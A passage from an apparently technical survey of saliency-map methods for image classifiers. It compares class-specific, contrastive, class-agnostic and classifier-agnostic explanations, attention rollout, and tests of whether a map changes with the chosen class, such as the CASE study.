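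*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much their explanations conflict. Because this changes the model to make the methods agree, their agreement is not evidence that either is faithful. *GRANITE* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree. It attributes disagreement to how methods mask absent features, as in the postcode example, and how they handle interactions between features, as in the AND/OR table. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. This is right for AND and OR, because occlusion and Shapley values together identify the function, but neither does so alone.

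Sarpong and Commey go furthest. They consider the question of which method is correct usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and they want every published map to come with a statement of its baseline, its definition of absence and its other assumptions. This is persuasive for conflicts like those in the table. It shouldn't excuse a LIME map with too few samples or an integral with too few steps, which are wrong by their own standards. (Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used generous sample sizes, so this kind of error probably explains little of their result.)

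Even a single method can give different explanations for models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of such models across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, the models differed on at least one of their three most important features, and in 8.0% they shared none of the three. In one comparison, sex was among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for a model built from decision trees. A fairness audit would therefore flag the first model and pass the second, although both had reached the same decision.

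## Choosing the output to explain: one class, a contrast between classes, or no class

A network with 1,000 classes computes 1,000 logits for every photograph. The output $f(x)$ in the formulas for integrated gradients, Shapley values or Grad-CAM could be any one of these logits, a probability, or the difference between two logits. The heatmap looks much the same in each case, but the choice can determine which feature gets the highest score.

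### Kinds of map

A single-class map scores each feature by how much it matters to one class. A contrastive map scores each feature by how far it favours one class over one or more others. A class-agnostic map doesn't depend on the choice of class, so each input has only one such map.

All three choices can start from a table that scores every feature for every class. Li, Fung and Abusitta (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Interpretable Feedforward Neural Network*, define an interpretation as an importance score for every feature and every class, including the classes the model did not predict. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, similarly define an explainer as a function that turns an input with $d$ features into a table with $d$ rows and one column per class. They explain a prediction with the column for the predicted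 class, which is a single-class map. Subtracting one column from another gives a contrastive map. Merging the columns, for instance by keeping the largest score in each row, gives a map that no longer depends on the class.

Subtracting one class's saliency map from another's is a safe way to explain the contrast between them only if the method satisfies the linearity axiom, because then the map of a difference between two logits equals the difference between their maps. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy it. Grad-CAM doesn't, because its final ReLU sets negative scores to zero before the maps are subtracted. Learned masks don't satisfy it either.

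Three other terms sound like "class-agnostic" but mean different things. An interpreter $g(x, c, f)$ takes an input, a class and a model, and each term concerns a different one of these or how the interpreter uses it:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class-agnostic | The map does not change with $c$ | One heatmap per photograph |
| Classifier-agnostic | The map describes no particular $f$ | A map of everything a good classifier could use |
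| Input-agnostic | There is no $x$ | A picture of what a model associates with a class |
| Model-agnostic | The method works for any $f$, because it needs only the model's outputs | LIME, Kernel SHAP |

A model-agnostic method still produces a map of one particular model. An input-agnostic method produces no heatmap of a photograph. In *Rethinking interpretation*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) take many independent samples, move each slightly towards a class by following the gradient of the loss, and accumulate the gradients into an image. For classifiers with a backdoor (a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen answer), these images contained traces of the trigger. The terms get mixed up in the literature. In *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) sometimes call their method class-agnostic, though it is both classifier-agnostic and class-agnostic.

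### A cat, a dog and the fur they share

Suppose a classifier has two classes and three features, all equal to 1 in the photograph: fur ($x_1$), pointed ears ($x_2$) and a lead ($x_3$). Its logits are

$$S_{\text{cat}} = 3x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad S_{\text{dog}} = 3x_1 + x_3,$$

which come to 5 and 4, so the probability of "cat" is 0.731. With a baseline of zero, gradient × input, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the same map of a linear function. Any difference between the columns below therefore comes from the choice of output.

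| Feature | Cat map | Dog map | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pointed ears | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lead | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Fur has the highest score in both single-class maps, but removing it lowers both logits by 3 and leaves the probability at 0.731. Someone who read only the cat map would therefore pick out the one feature that doesn't affect the choice between "cat" and "dog".

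The contrastive map can also be misread. Its zero for fur doesn't mean that the classifier ignores fur. Its −1 for the lead arises because the lead raises the dog logit, not because it lowers the cat logit, which doesn't depend on the lead.

What happens if we explain the probability of "cat" instead of its logit? For two classes, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial P_{\text{cat}}}{\partial x_i} = P_{\text{cat}}\, P_{\text{dog}} \left( \frac{\partial S_{\text{cat}}}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial S_{\text{dog}}}{\partial x_i} \right).$$

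Here the factor in front is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, so the gradient is 0.197 times (0, 2, −1). A gradient map of a probability is therefore a contrastive map, whether or not the person who made it had a contrast in mind. Only the scale differs, and most heatmaps rescale the scores anyway. (The factor does become tiny when the classifier is very confident. At a probability of 0.9999 it is about 0.0001, and the difference between logits is then numerically safer.)

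### Adding the same function to every logit

Now add $10x_3$ to both logits. For this photograph, they become 15 and 14. The gap between them stays the same for every input, so no probability changes. But the cat map changes from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 2, 10). In that map, the lead is now the most important feature for "cat", even though a lead still makes "cat" less likely. The contrast is still (0, 2, −1).

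Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this argument for any classifier that ends in a softmax. Let $q(x)$ be any function of the input. Adding it to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the softmax by the same number:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + q(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + q(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}.$$

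Adding the same function $q$ of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but it adds the gradient of $q$ to the gradient of every logit. A suitable choice of $q$ can therefore produce almost any pattern in the saliency map. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that single logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own, and they point out that much of the field relies on them, including Grad-CAM and the original gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues.

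This also works on a full-sized network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an alteration to VGG19, a standard image classifier, that leaves its probabilities unchanged. On football photographs, Grad-CAM maps of the altered network's logits kept highlighting the upper left corner, while maps computed from the probabilities didn't change.

The tables of features by classes have the same weakness. Vo and colleagues train an explainer so that its table, after a softmax, predicts how the classifier labels copies of the input with some features missing. Adding the same number to all of one feature's scores doesn't change these predictions, so the fit can't determine how high those scores should be overall. A penalty on large scores determines that instead.

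The altered classifier is a different network, and its cat logit really does rise by 10 when a lead appears, so the map of that logit is correct. But a single logit doesn't determine the prediction. The loss doesn't depend on the part that all logits share, so training does little to control it. An ordinary network could therefore have a large shared part that nobody would notice from its predictions.

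The argument does not apply to networks that give each logit its own probability, such as those that can assign several labels to one photograph. Adding the same amount to every logit would change those probabilities. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, also exempt regression and two-class models with a single output. The two-class model's output is already a contrast, because its weight for a feature corresponds to the difference between two classes' weights.

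If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that ordinary networks produce maps that look so sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation. One can treat $e^{S_c(x)}$ as an unnormalised probability density over images of class $c$. With equally common classes, the gradient of the logit is then

$$\nabla S_c(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid c),$$

which is the direction in which the image becomes more typical of the class. If this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images, the gradients will trace realistic features. To test the idea, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with an extra term that pulls the implicit density towards the data. Its gradients became more structured and did better as explanations, and pushing the density away from the data had the opposite effect. (The extra term also lowered the network's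 accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2%.)

This supports the hypothesis but doesn't show that it accounts for ordinary training, which Srinivas and Fleuret only conjecture. If they are right, a gradient map of the "cat" logit partly shows what cats look like and could look convincing without showing much about how the network distinguishes cats from dogs.

Using probabilities instead of logits removes the shift but not every ambiguity. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that two models can have nearly equal losses and very different loss gradients. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by as much as 10.

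### Contrasts among many classes

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?". Wang and Wang cite work in philosophy and psychology arguing that people who ask for an explanation of a classification usually mean the second question. There is only one possible Q when there are two classes, but with more classes someone has to decide how much each alternative counts.

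Add a third class to the example, "tractor", with a logit of 0 for every input. There are then three common ways to contrast "cat" with the rest:

| Contrast | What it subtracts from the cat map | Fur | Ears | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average of the other classes' maps | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Max | The map of the highest-scoring rival | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Weighted | An average that favours likelier rivals | 0.05 | 2 | −0.98 |

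Fur gets a high score under the mean contrast because it separates cats from tractors. That is correct, but it isn't much use to someone who wonders why the answer wasn't "dog". The max contrast drops every class except the strongest rival. Wang and Wang propose the weighted version as a compromise:

$$R_i^c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k R_i^k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j \neq c} e^{S_j}}.$$

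The weights are a softmax over the rivals alone. In the example, "dog" gets 0.982 and "tractor" 0.018.

The weighted contrast is also what the gradient of a probability measures. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \Big( \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k \Big) = P_c (1 - P_c) \Big( \nabla S_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k \nabla S_k \Big),$$

because each rival's probability is $P_k = (1 - P_c)\,\alpha_k$. So nobody has to compute 1,000 maps and combine them. One backward pass that starts from the probability does the job. Wang and Wang show that this also holds for gradient × input and for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. For integrated gradients the two can differ when there are more than two classes, since the weights change along the path from the baseline.

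In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network mistook a photograph of a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar, giving the albatross a probability of 0.221 and the fulmar 0.731. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both species. Wang and Wang then blurred every pixel with a negative score in the albatross map, which should have left the evidence for "albatross", but the albatross probability fell to 0.013. When they instead blurred the pixels with negative scores in the weighted contrast, it rose to 0.835.

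The problem is at least as bad for layer-wise relevance propagation. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows a photograph of a zebra and an elephant for which the method gives the same map for either class, with both animals marked. Two contrastive versions of the method mark only the zebra for "zebra". Wang and Wang explain that single-class maps tend to resemble each other because all classes share every layer before the last, and a method that starts from one logit uses only that class's part of the last layer.

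The contrastive versions always produced different maps for different classes, but the maps didn't always make sense for every class. Getting different maps isn't evidence of faithfulness, because subtracting one class's map from another's gives opposite results for the two classes even when both maps are noise.

### A reproduction of the weighted contrast

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) independently checked Wang and Wang's results in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, writing their own code and repeating the main experiments. In the first experiment, they altered photographs very slightly in the direction given by a gradient map, for nine ImageNet networks. Following each map raised the output that the map was meant to explain. Following the weighted or the max contrast raised the class's probability, along with the network's accuracy, while following the plain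 gradient or the mean contrast raised the logit instead.

The second experiment used photographs of 200 bird species and kept only the photographs for which the network gave its second choice a probability above 0.1. The second choice started with 28.8% of the top two classes' combined probability, and the first choice with 71.2%. Eriksson and colleagues then blurred everything outside the positive regions of each class's map. The second choice's share rose to 46.1% with its Grad-CAM map and to 75.9% with the weighted contrast. The first choice's share rose to 74.7% with Grad-CAM and to 85.8% with the weighted contrast.

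They also confirmed that the mean contrast is almost indistinguishable from no contrast when there are many classes, because each rival class's map then has very little weight. The method generally worked with vision transformers and a variant of Grad-CAM. With FullGrad, the contrastive maps were negative everywhere and usable only after rescaling.

The heatmaps in the reproduction had much larger negative areas than the originals, probably because the original paper doesn't describe how its authors drew them. The paper's equations for altering the photographs also contained errors, and its authors confirmed that they had allowed changes three times as large as they had reported.

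The blurring results favour the weighted contrast partly because they measure success by the balance of probability between classes, and the weighted contrast is the gradient of a probability. The results are good evidence that the weighted contrast does what its designers intended, but they don't show that a map of the logit explains the logit incorrectly.

### Attention rollout and a class-specific alternative

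Some maps leave out the class. The best known come from transformers, which cut a photograph into patches and represent each patch, or each word of a text, as a token. In every block, each token draws information from the others in proportion to its attention weights. One extra token, the classification token, gathers information from the whole input, and the last layer computes the logits from it.

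Attention rollout follows this flow of information back to the patches. Let $A^{(b)}$ be the table of attention weights in block $b$, averaged over the block's parallel attention heads. In the notation of Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, where $B$ is the number of blocks, the map comes from the product

$$(I + A^{(1)}) \cdot (I + A^{(2)}) \cdots (I + A^{(B)}).$$

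The identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connections, which carry each token's content past the block unchanged. Multiplying the tables includes indirect influence. If the classification token draws on patch 1, and patch 1 had earlier drawn on patch 2, then patch 2 gets some of the credit. The map is the row for the classification token, which holds one score per patch.

The formula does not depend on the class, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, it gives the same map for the class "cat" as for the class "dog". It also leaves out everything a transformer computes besides attention weights, and it does not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

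Chefer and colleagues bring the class in by replacing each attention table with

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h \big( \nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)} \big)^+.$$

$\nabla A^{(b)}$ is the gradient of the chosen class's output with respect to the attention weights, and $R^{(b)}$ is the relevance that a version of layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to those weights. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry, and the plus sign keeps only positive values. The mean is over the heads. The final step multiplies the tables as in rollout.

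The methods were compared on a vision transformer. One test masked pixels in order of their scores in the map and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve. Another compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects.

| Test | Rollout | Grad-CAM | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores masked first (lower is better) | 20.05 | 34.06 | 17.03 |
| Lowest scores masked first (higher is better) | 53.1 | 41.52 | 54.16 |
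| Pixels on the correct side of the outline | 73.5% | 64.4% | 79.7% |

Chefer and colleagues' class-specific method scores best in every test, but in the masking tests rollout is close behind and well ahead of Grad-CAM, which is also class-specific. Chefer and colleagues had to adapt Grad-CAM to the transformer, which may have hurt its results. Many ImageNet photographs have one main object, and a map that marks it will do well without any information about the class. A class-specific map should have a clearer advantage when a photograph contains objects of two classes. Chefer and colleagues show several such photographs. Only Grad-CAM and their own method gave different maps for the two classes, and Grad-CAM's maps were unconvincing.

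They also found that a method can be class-agnostic in practice even if its formula includes a class. When they explained the true class instead of the predicted one, layer-wise relevance propagation's masking scores changed by at most 0.01, while their own method's scores improved by about one point. These differences understate the effect of the class, because the two classes are the same whenever the network is right, which it usually is.

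*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests two versions of one method that differ only in whether gradients for a class weight the attention. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the class-specific version was better at finding the regions whose removal lowers the model's output (0.282 against 0.323, where lower is better). The gain is small compared with the variation between images (a standard deviation of about 0.15). Grad-CAM scored 0.414, again worse than plain rollout at 0.345.

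Rollout is still used for this reason. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) apply it to bird photographs alongside a class-specific method. They argue that a class-agnostic map is still informative about where a network focuses when each photograph contains a single labelled object. Such a map can show, for instance, how much of its brightness falls on the background, but not why the network chose one species over another.

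### A mask for every class

An explainer can also be a network in its own right. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, train one that takes a photograph and returns a mask for every class in a single pass, which amounts to a full table of features by classes. The classifier it explains stays frozen. During training, the explainer's masks for all the classes that are present merge into one target mask, and the loss has four parts:

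- The classifier should still give the right labels when it sees only what the target mask keeps.
- It should be as uncertain as possible when it sees only the rest.
- The masks should be small, though each mask for a class that is present must cover a minimum area.
- The masks should be smooth.

The first part requires a sufficient region, and for the goldfinch the head alone would be enough. The second requires that no useful evidence remain outside the mask, so the mask must also cover the wing.

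Stalder and colleagues tested whether the masks are specific to their classes. They applied either the cat mask or the dog mask to photographs containing a cat and recorded the classifier's average probability for "cat", which was 72.8% without a mask. The table below includes RISE, which builds a map from the effects of many random masks, and RTIS, an earlier trained explainer that they adapted.

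| Method | "Cat" with the cat mask | "Cat" with the dog mask |
|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 60.6% | 6.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7% | 9.0% |
| RISE | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| RTIS | 72.6% | 59.2% |

There are 20 classes, so a classifier with no information would give each about 5%. The dog mask from the new explainer hides nearly all the evidence for a cat. RTIS preserves the most with the right mask, but it preserves almost as much with the wrong one, so a high score in the first column means little without the second column for comparison.

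A network that had only learned to outline cats and dogs would also pass this test. The explainer could end up doing something similar, because Stalder and colleagues train it on the photographs' true labels and not on the classifier's predictions. They chose this partly so that it would also learn masks for objects the classifier misses, and they assume that the classifier makes few mistakes on its training data. Some of the masks suggest that the explainer does learn what the classifier uses. It marks the tracks along with the trains, as do the other methods they tried, and it marks much of the water around one boat. Stalder and colleagues list the boat among their less precise results, but note that the classifier may well use the water.

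### Maps tied to no classifier

Żołna and colleagues look for every part of an image that any classifier could use. They train a network $m$ that turns an image $x$ into a mask, with values near 1 for pixels that help classification. Training rewards masks whose removal leaves a classifier $f$ confused:

$$S(m, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ \mathcal{H}\big( f((1 - m(x_n)) \odot x_n) \big) - \lambda \lVert m(x_n) \rVert_1 \Big].$$

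The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes, and the second term keeps the mask from covering everything. With one fixed classifier, the aim is to maximise $S(m, f)$, and the result depends on that classifier. The classifier-agnostic version maximises the average over all possible classifiers,

$$m = \arg\max_{m'} \; \mathbb{E}_f \big[ S(m', f) \big],$$

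with more weight on those that still classify well after the masking. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the training loop approximates it:

1. The classifier takes one training step on complete and masked images, and so learns to use evidence that the mask has missed.
2. The program adds this version of the classifier to a pool and draws one version from the pool, choosing the newest half the time.
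3. The mask network takes one step towards masks that confuse the version drawn.
4. The program discards some old versions, and the loop starts again.

Żołna and colleagues illustrate the difference with images that consist of two identical halves side by side. Two equally accurate classifiers each use only one half, the first the left and the second the right. A map for each classifier should mark the half it uses. The classifier-agnostic map has to mark both halves, since otherwise one of the classifiers would still recognise the image from the unmarked half.

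They then drew a box around the largest marked region in each ImageNet validation image and compared it with the true box around the object. The localisation error was 36.1% for the classifier-agnostic maps and 53.5% for a baseline with the same architecture and a fixed classifier. The masks also worked on other classifiers, including 20 new copies of the same architecture and 17 published networks. An algorithm filled in the masked areas from their surroundings, and the resulting images were harder for these networks to classify than those made with the baseline's masks, which had left some of the evidence uncovered.

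A classifier-agnostic map can score higher than a faithful map without explaining the classifier better. For the classifier that uses only the left half, a faithful map covers one of the two copies of the object and would lose points for missing the other. The classifier-agnostic map covers both and would get a full score, but half of what it highlights has no effect on this classifier's output. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a map of everything that any good classifier could use would include the wolf, which might wrongly reassure a reader that this classifier relies on the animal.

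We also can't infer what the fixed classifier used from the baseline's poor score, because the baseline's masks suffered from adversarial artifacts, the same problem that produced the swirls on the rim of Fong and Vedaldi's cup. The comparison is good evidence that training against a changing classifier is a better way to find objects. Żołna and colleagues report that their mask network works reasonably well even for classes left out of its training. This is useful for finding objects, but it is a reason for caution when using the masks to explain one model.

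Methods meant to explain one model usually start from the photograph's label, and the perfect map for a label marks exactly the pixels that support it. Akhtar and Jalwana think that a method aiming for this map may also end up explaining a perfect classifier instead of the actual model. Their argument shows that this can happen but not how often. It is still a reason to distrust a map that outlines the object very neatly.

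### Matching the target to the question

| Question | Output or map to ask for |
|---|---|
| What drives a model with one output, or one of several independent labels? | That output alone |
| Why this class and not that one? | The difference between the two logits |
| Why this class and not any of the others? | The class's probability, or the weighted contrast |
| What supports each of several objects in one photograph? | A map or mask for every class |
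| Where does the network focus when there is only one object? | A class-agnostic map will do |
| What in this image could any good model use? | A classifier-agnostic map |
| What does the model associate with a class in general? | An input-agnostic picture |

The choice of rival class changes what a contrastive map explains. For a misclassified photograph, the natural rival is the correct class. If a classifier labels an albatross as a fulmar, someone who wants to know why should ask for the contrast between those two classes. In medicine, Żołna and colleagues suggest that a doctor may want to see every region that could affect a diagnosis, not just the ones that a particular classifier used. An auditor who has to approve that classifier needs to see only the regions it used.

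The reader of a finished map often has to work out which output it explains. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers in PyTorch, a popular programming library, usually output logits, so widely used tools such as Captum explain logits even with methods whose inventors had probabilities in mind. If a method satisfies completeness, the total of the scores can show which output was explained, because a total above 1 can't come from a probability. In the two-class example, integrated gradients add up to 5 for the cat logit and to 0.231 for the cat probability, which rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.731.

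## Testing whether the map changes with the class

If a map explains "goldfinch", it should change when someone asks for "thistle" instead. If it stays the same, it is a class-agnostic map, even if its formula includes a class. Anyone who can run the model can check this:

1. Run the model on one input and note the two likeliest classes.
2. Make a map for each class, with the same method and settings.
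3. Mark the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in each map.
4. Compute the share of marked pixels that the two maps have in common.
5. Repeat this for many inputs, and compare the median overlap with a threshold fixed in advance.

The overlap in step 4 is Krishna and colleagues' feature agreement, applied to two classes instead of two methods. Identical maps score 100%, and two maps of random dots score about 5%. Random dots would therefore pass easily, so failing the test can reveal a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is faithful. Marking more pixels raises the overlap, so results are comparable only when the same percentage of pixels is marked.

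### The CASE study

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, ran this test with a lenient threshold of 50%. They compared five methods from the Grad-CAM family with their own method, CASE (Contrastive Activation for Class-Sensitive Explanations). They used four convolutional networks and two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-100. For each network and dataset, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept those the network classified correctly.

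A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then compared the overlaps with 50%. It ranks the images by how far their overlap lies from 50% and weighs the ranks below that line against the ranks above it. A method passes if the p-value is under 0.05, which is evidence that its median overlap is below 50%. These are the p-values on ImageNet, with passes in bold:

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, last normalisation |
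|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | **< 0.0001** | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | **< 0.0001** | **0.018** | **< 0.0001** | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | **< 0.0001** | 1 |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 1 | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | 1 |
| Score-CAM | **< 0.0001** | 1 | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** |
| CASE | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** |

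Grad-CAM fails on three of the four networks. This test is one-sided, so a p-value of 1 means the overlaps are clearly above 50%, while 0.87 is less decisive. A pass doesn't mean much, because with this many images a median overlap of 45% would be enough.

DenseNet is an exception only at its last convolution, where every method passes. At the normalisation layer just before the classifier, only Score-CAM and CASE pass. Williamson and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. Fewer than 20 of the convolution's channels (feature maps) are active for an average class, compared with several hundred in the other networks, and they think these few channels are highly specific to the class.

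The maps may instead differ between classes because they leave out most of what the classes share. In the standard DenseNet-201, that convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so a map computed there covers a small part of the evidence. Williamson and colleagues also retrained DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with five random seeds, and every method passed each time. That rules out luck in training, but not an effect of the choice of layer.

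### How CASE separates the classes

CASE starts from the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the feature maps, as Grad-CAM does. It then looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with this one, averages their gradients, and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction. With $\gamma$ for the target's gradient and $\bar\gamma$ for the average of the rivals', the projection step is

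$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2 + \epsilon}\, \bar\gamma,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The map is the sum of the feature maps weighted by $\gamma^{\perp}$, with negative values set to zero.

In the cat and dog classifier, the gradients for fur, ears and lead were (3, 2, 0) for "cat" and (3, 0, 1) for "dog". Projecting the dog's direction out of the cat's gradient leaves (0.3, 2, −0.9), close to the (0, 2, −1) that subtraction gives. But the projection doesn't fully cancel what the logits share. After adding $10x_3$ to both logits, subtraction still gives (0, 2, −1), while the projection gives about (0.25, 2, −0.07), which removes almost all of the lead's evidence against "cat".

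If the two gradients were parallel, the remaining gradient would be zero. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found none in which it was less than a ten-thousandth of the original. So none of those maps was blank, but some could still be faint, and a faint map looks as bright as a strong one when its heatmap is rescaled to the full colour range.

Williamson and colleagues were testing their own method, CASE, against five rivals, and the setup favors it. CASE removes what a class shares with the classes most often confused with it, and the runner-up will often be one of those. None of the five rivals subtracts anything. The researchers discuss other contrastive methods but did not run them, and they acknowledge that this limits any claim that CASE is better in general.

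Their second experiment was less favourable to CASE. They removed the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On DenseNet and ResNet, CASE did not differ significantly from any rival, and on ConvNeXt it beat Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. On VGG the average drop was 0.132 for CASE, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM, and both differences were significant. (The paper's text says that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but its own figures give Grad-CAM++ only 0.102.)

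Williamson and colleagues suggest that the features unique to a class are not necessarily the ones whose removal lowers its probability most. This makes sense when there are many classes, because the features two dog breeds share also distinguish them from hundreds of other classes. Deleting those shared features can therefore lower the predicted breed's probability more than deleting the detail that distinguishes the two breeds.

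### Earlier evidence: the husky and the flute

Rudin raised this worry before the test existed. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) printed two maps of one photograph of a dog, showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute", and the two looked essentially the same. Rudin objected to the habit of showing only the map for the correct class, because a reader who sees the husky map alone will find it convincing. The maps could be identical for every class even if the model were always wrong.

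That picture is a single example, chosen to make a point, but measurements soon followed. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, correlated the maps for the most likely and least likely classes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. On the network VGG16, the correlation was close to 1 for guided backpropagation and for excitation backpropagation, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation, but negative for Grad-CAM. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) found almost identical guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "bed", and attributed this to the method acting like an edge detector. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, compared seven methods on one image and found most of them insensitive to the class, with Grad-CAM the exception.

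These results are historical, and they show how hard it is to choose a measure. Rebuffi and colleagues wanted a correlation near zero, reasoning that a map for an absent class should be uninformative. *Quantitative Evaluations* counted the lowest correlation as the best, so a method that marks exactly the opposite regions would score best.

A large average difference between maps can also be misleading. As part of a test of their own method, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 1,000 images. Deep Taylor decomposition, another relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, had a fairly large average distance. But on individual images, either its two maps were almost the same or one was entirely zero because that class had a negative logit. They concluded that the method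 was insensitive to the class.

### When similar maps are correct

Grad-CAM was the exception in the older tests but failed on three networks in the newer one, most likely because the tests chose the second class differently. The older tests mostly compared the top class with an unlikely or arbitrary one. Williamson and colleagues compared it with the runner-up, which is often a closely related class on ImageNet because the dataset includes many dog breeds.

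A recent result is consistent with this. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) compared Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class and a random other class using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. For conventionally trained ResNets, the similarity was 0.20 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet and 0.003 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Blank maps may partly explain the CIFAR-10 figure, since Grad-CAM's final ReLU makes the map zero everywhere when all the evidence counts against a class. The comparison with the CASE study is only suggestive because the measure and the training data differ.

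Similar maps for related classes may be correct, as when fur scores high in both the cat map and the dog map. When a photograph shows one dog and the two most likely classes are both breeds of dog, the evidence for each has to come from the same animal. Williamson and colleagues expect the maps for "terrier" and "poodle" to differ less than those for "airplane" and "barbell", but their test doesn't sort pairs of classes by how closely they are related.

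The failure on ResNet supports this reply. A ResNet is one of the networks where Grad-CAM, computed from the last feature maps, gives each location its actual share of the logit, except that it discards negative shares. If the maps were computed from that layer, heavy overlap means that the two logits really do depend on the same places. The maps are then correct for each logit, but they can't show why the model scored one breed above the other, which requires a contrastive map.

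The method can still be at fault in other settings, such as when Grad-CAM is applied to earlier layers. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, so every location gets the same weights and only the feature maps vary from place to place. Early feature maps respond to cats and dogs alike, so the saliency map marks both.

How a network is trained also affects how similar the two classes' maps are. The similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.34 when Arrighi and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive learning, which groups images of the same class together. A low score in a class-sensitivity test therefore applies to a method on a particular network, not to the method alone.

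### Photographs with two different objects

Testing a method on photographs that contain two different objects in different places helps separate shared evidence from a faulty method. If a cat is on the left and a dog is on the right, a method that ignores the class puts its brightest point in the same spot for both, so it can be right about at most one of them. *RISE* (2018), which uses random masks, opens with a photograph of a bird and a person, to which the network gives probabilities of 100% and 39%, and shows a separate map for each. Because these probabilities add up to more than 100%, the two classes aren't competing for a single label. Deng and colleagues show a harder case, a photograph of a bull mastiff and a tiger cat, for which guided backpropagation and two other methods give almost the same map for both animals.

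Rebuffi and colleagues used this design on a larger scale, with a benchmark called the pointing game. They made a map for every class present in a photograph, and counted a hit if the brightest point fell on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of it. The difficult subset contains only cases where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Always pointing at the centre scores 42.4% there. The table gives each method's score at its best layer:

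| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.3% | 74.0% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 82.2% | 67.0% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 71.5% | 57.8% |
| Guided backpropagation | 67.9% | 53.0% |

Grad-CAM can evidently tell objects apart on ResNet and VGG, two of the three network families where it failed the runner-up test. This further suggests that much of the overlap between its maps on those two families came from evidence shared by both classes. The last two methods, whose maps hardly changed with the class, do worst. They still do better than always choosing the centre of the image, because a map that marks whatever is conspicuous will often land on the right object by chance.

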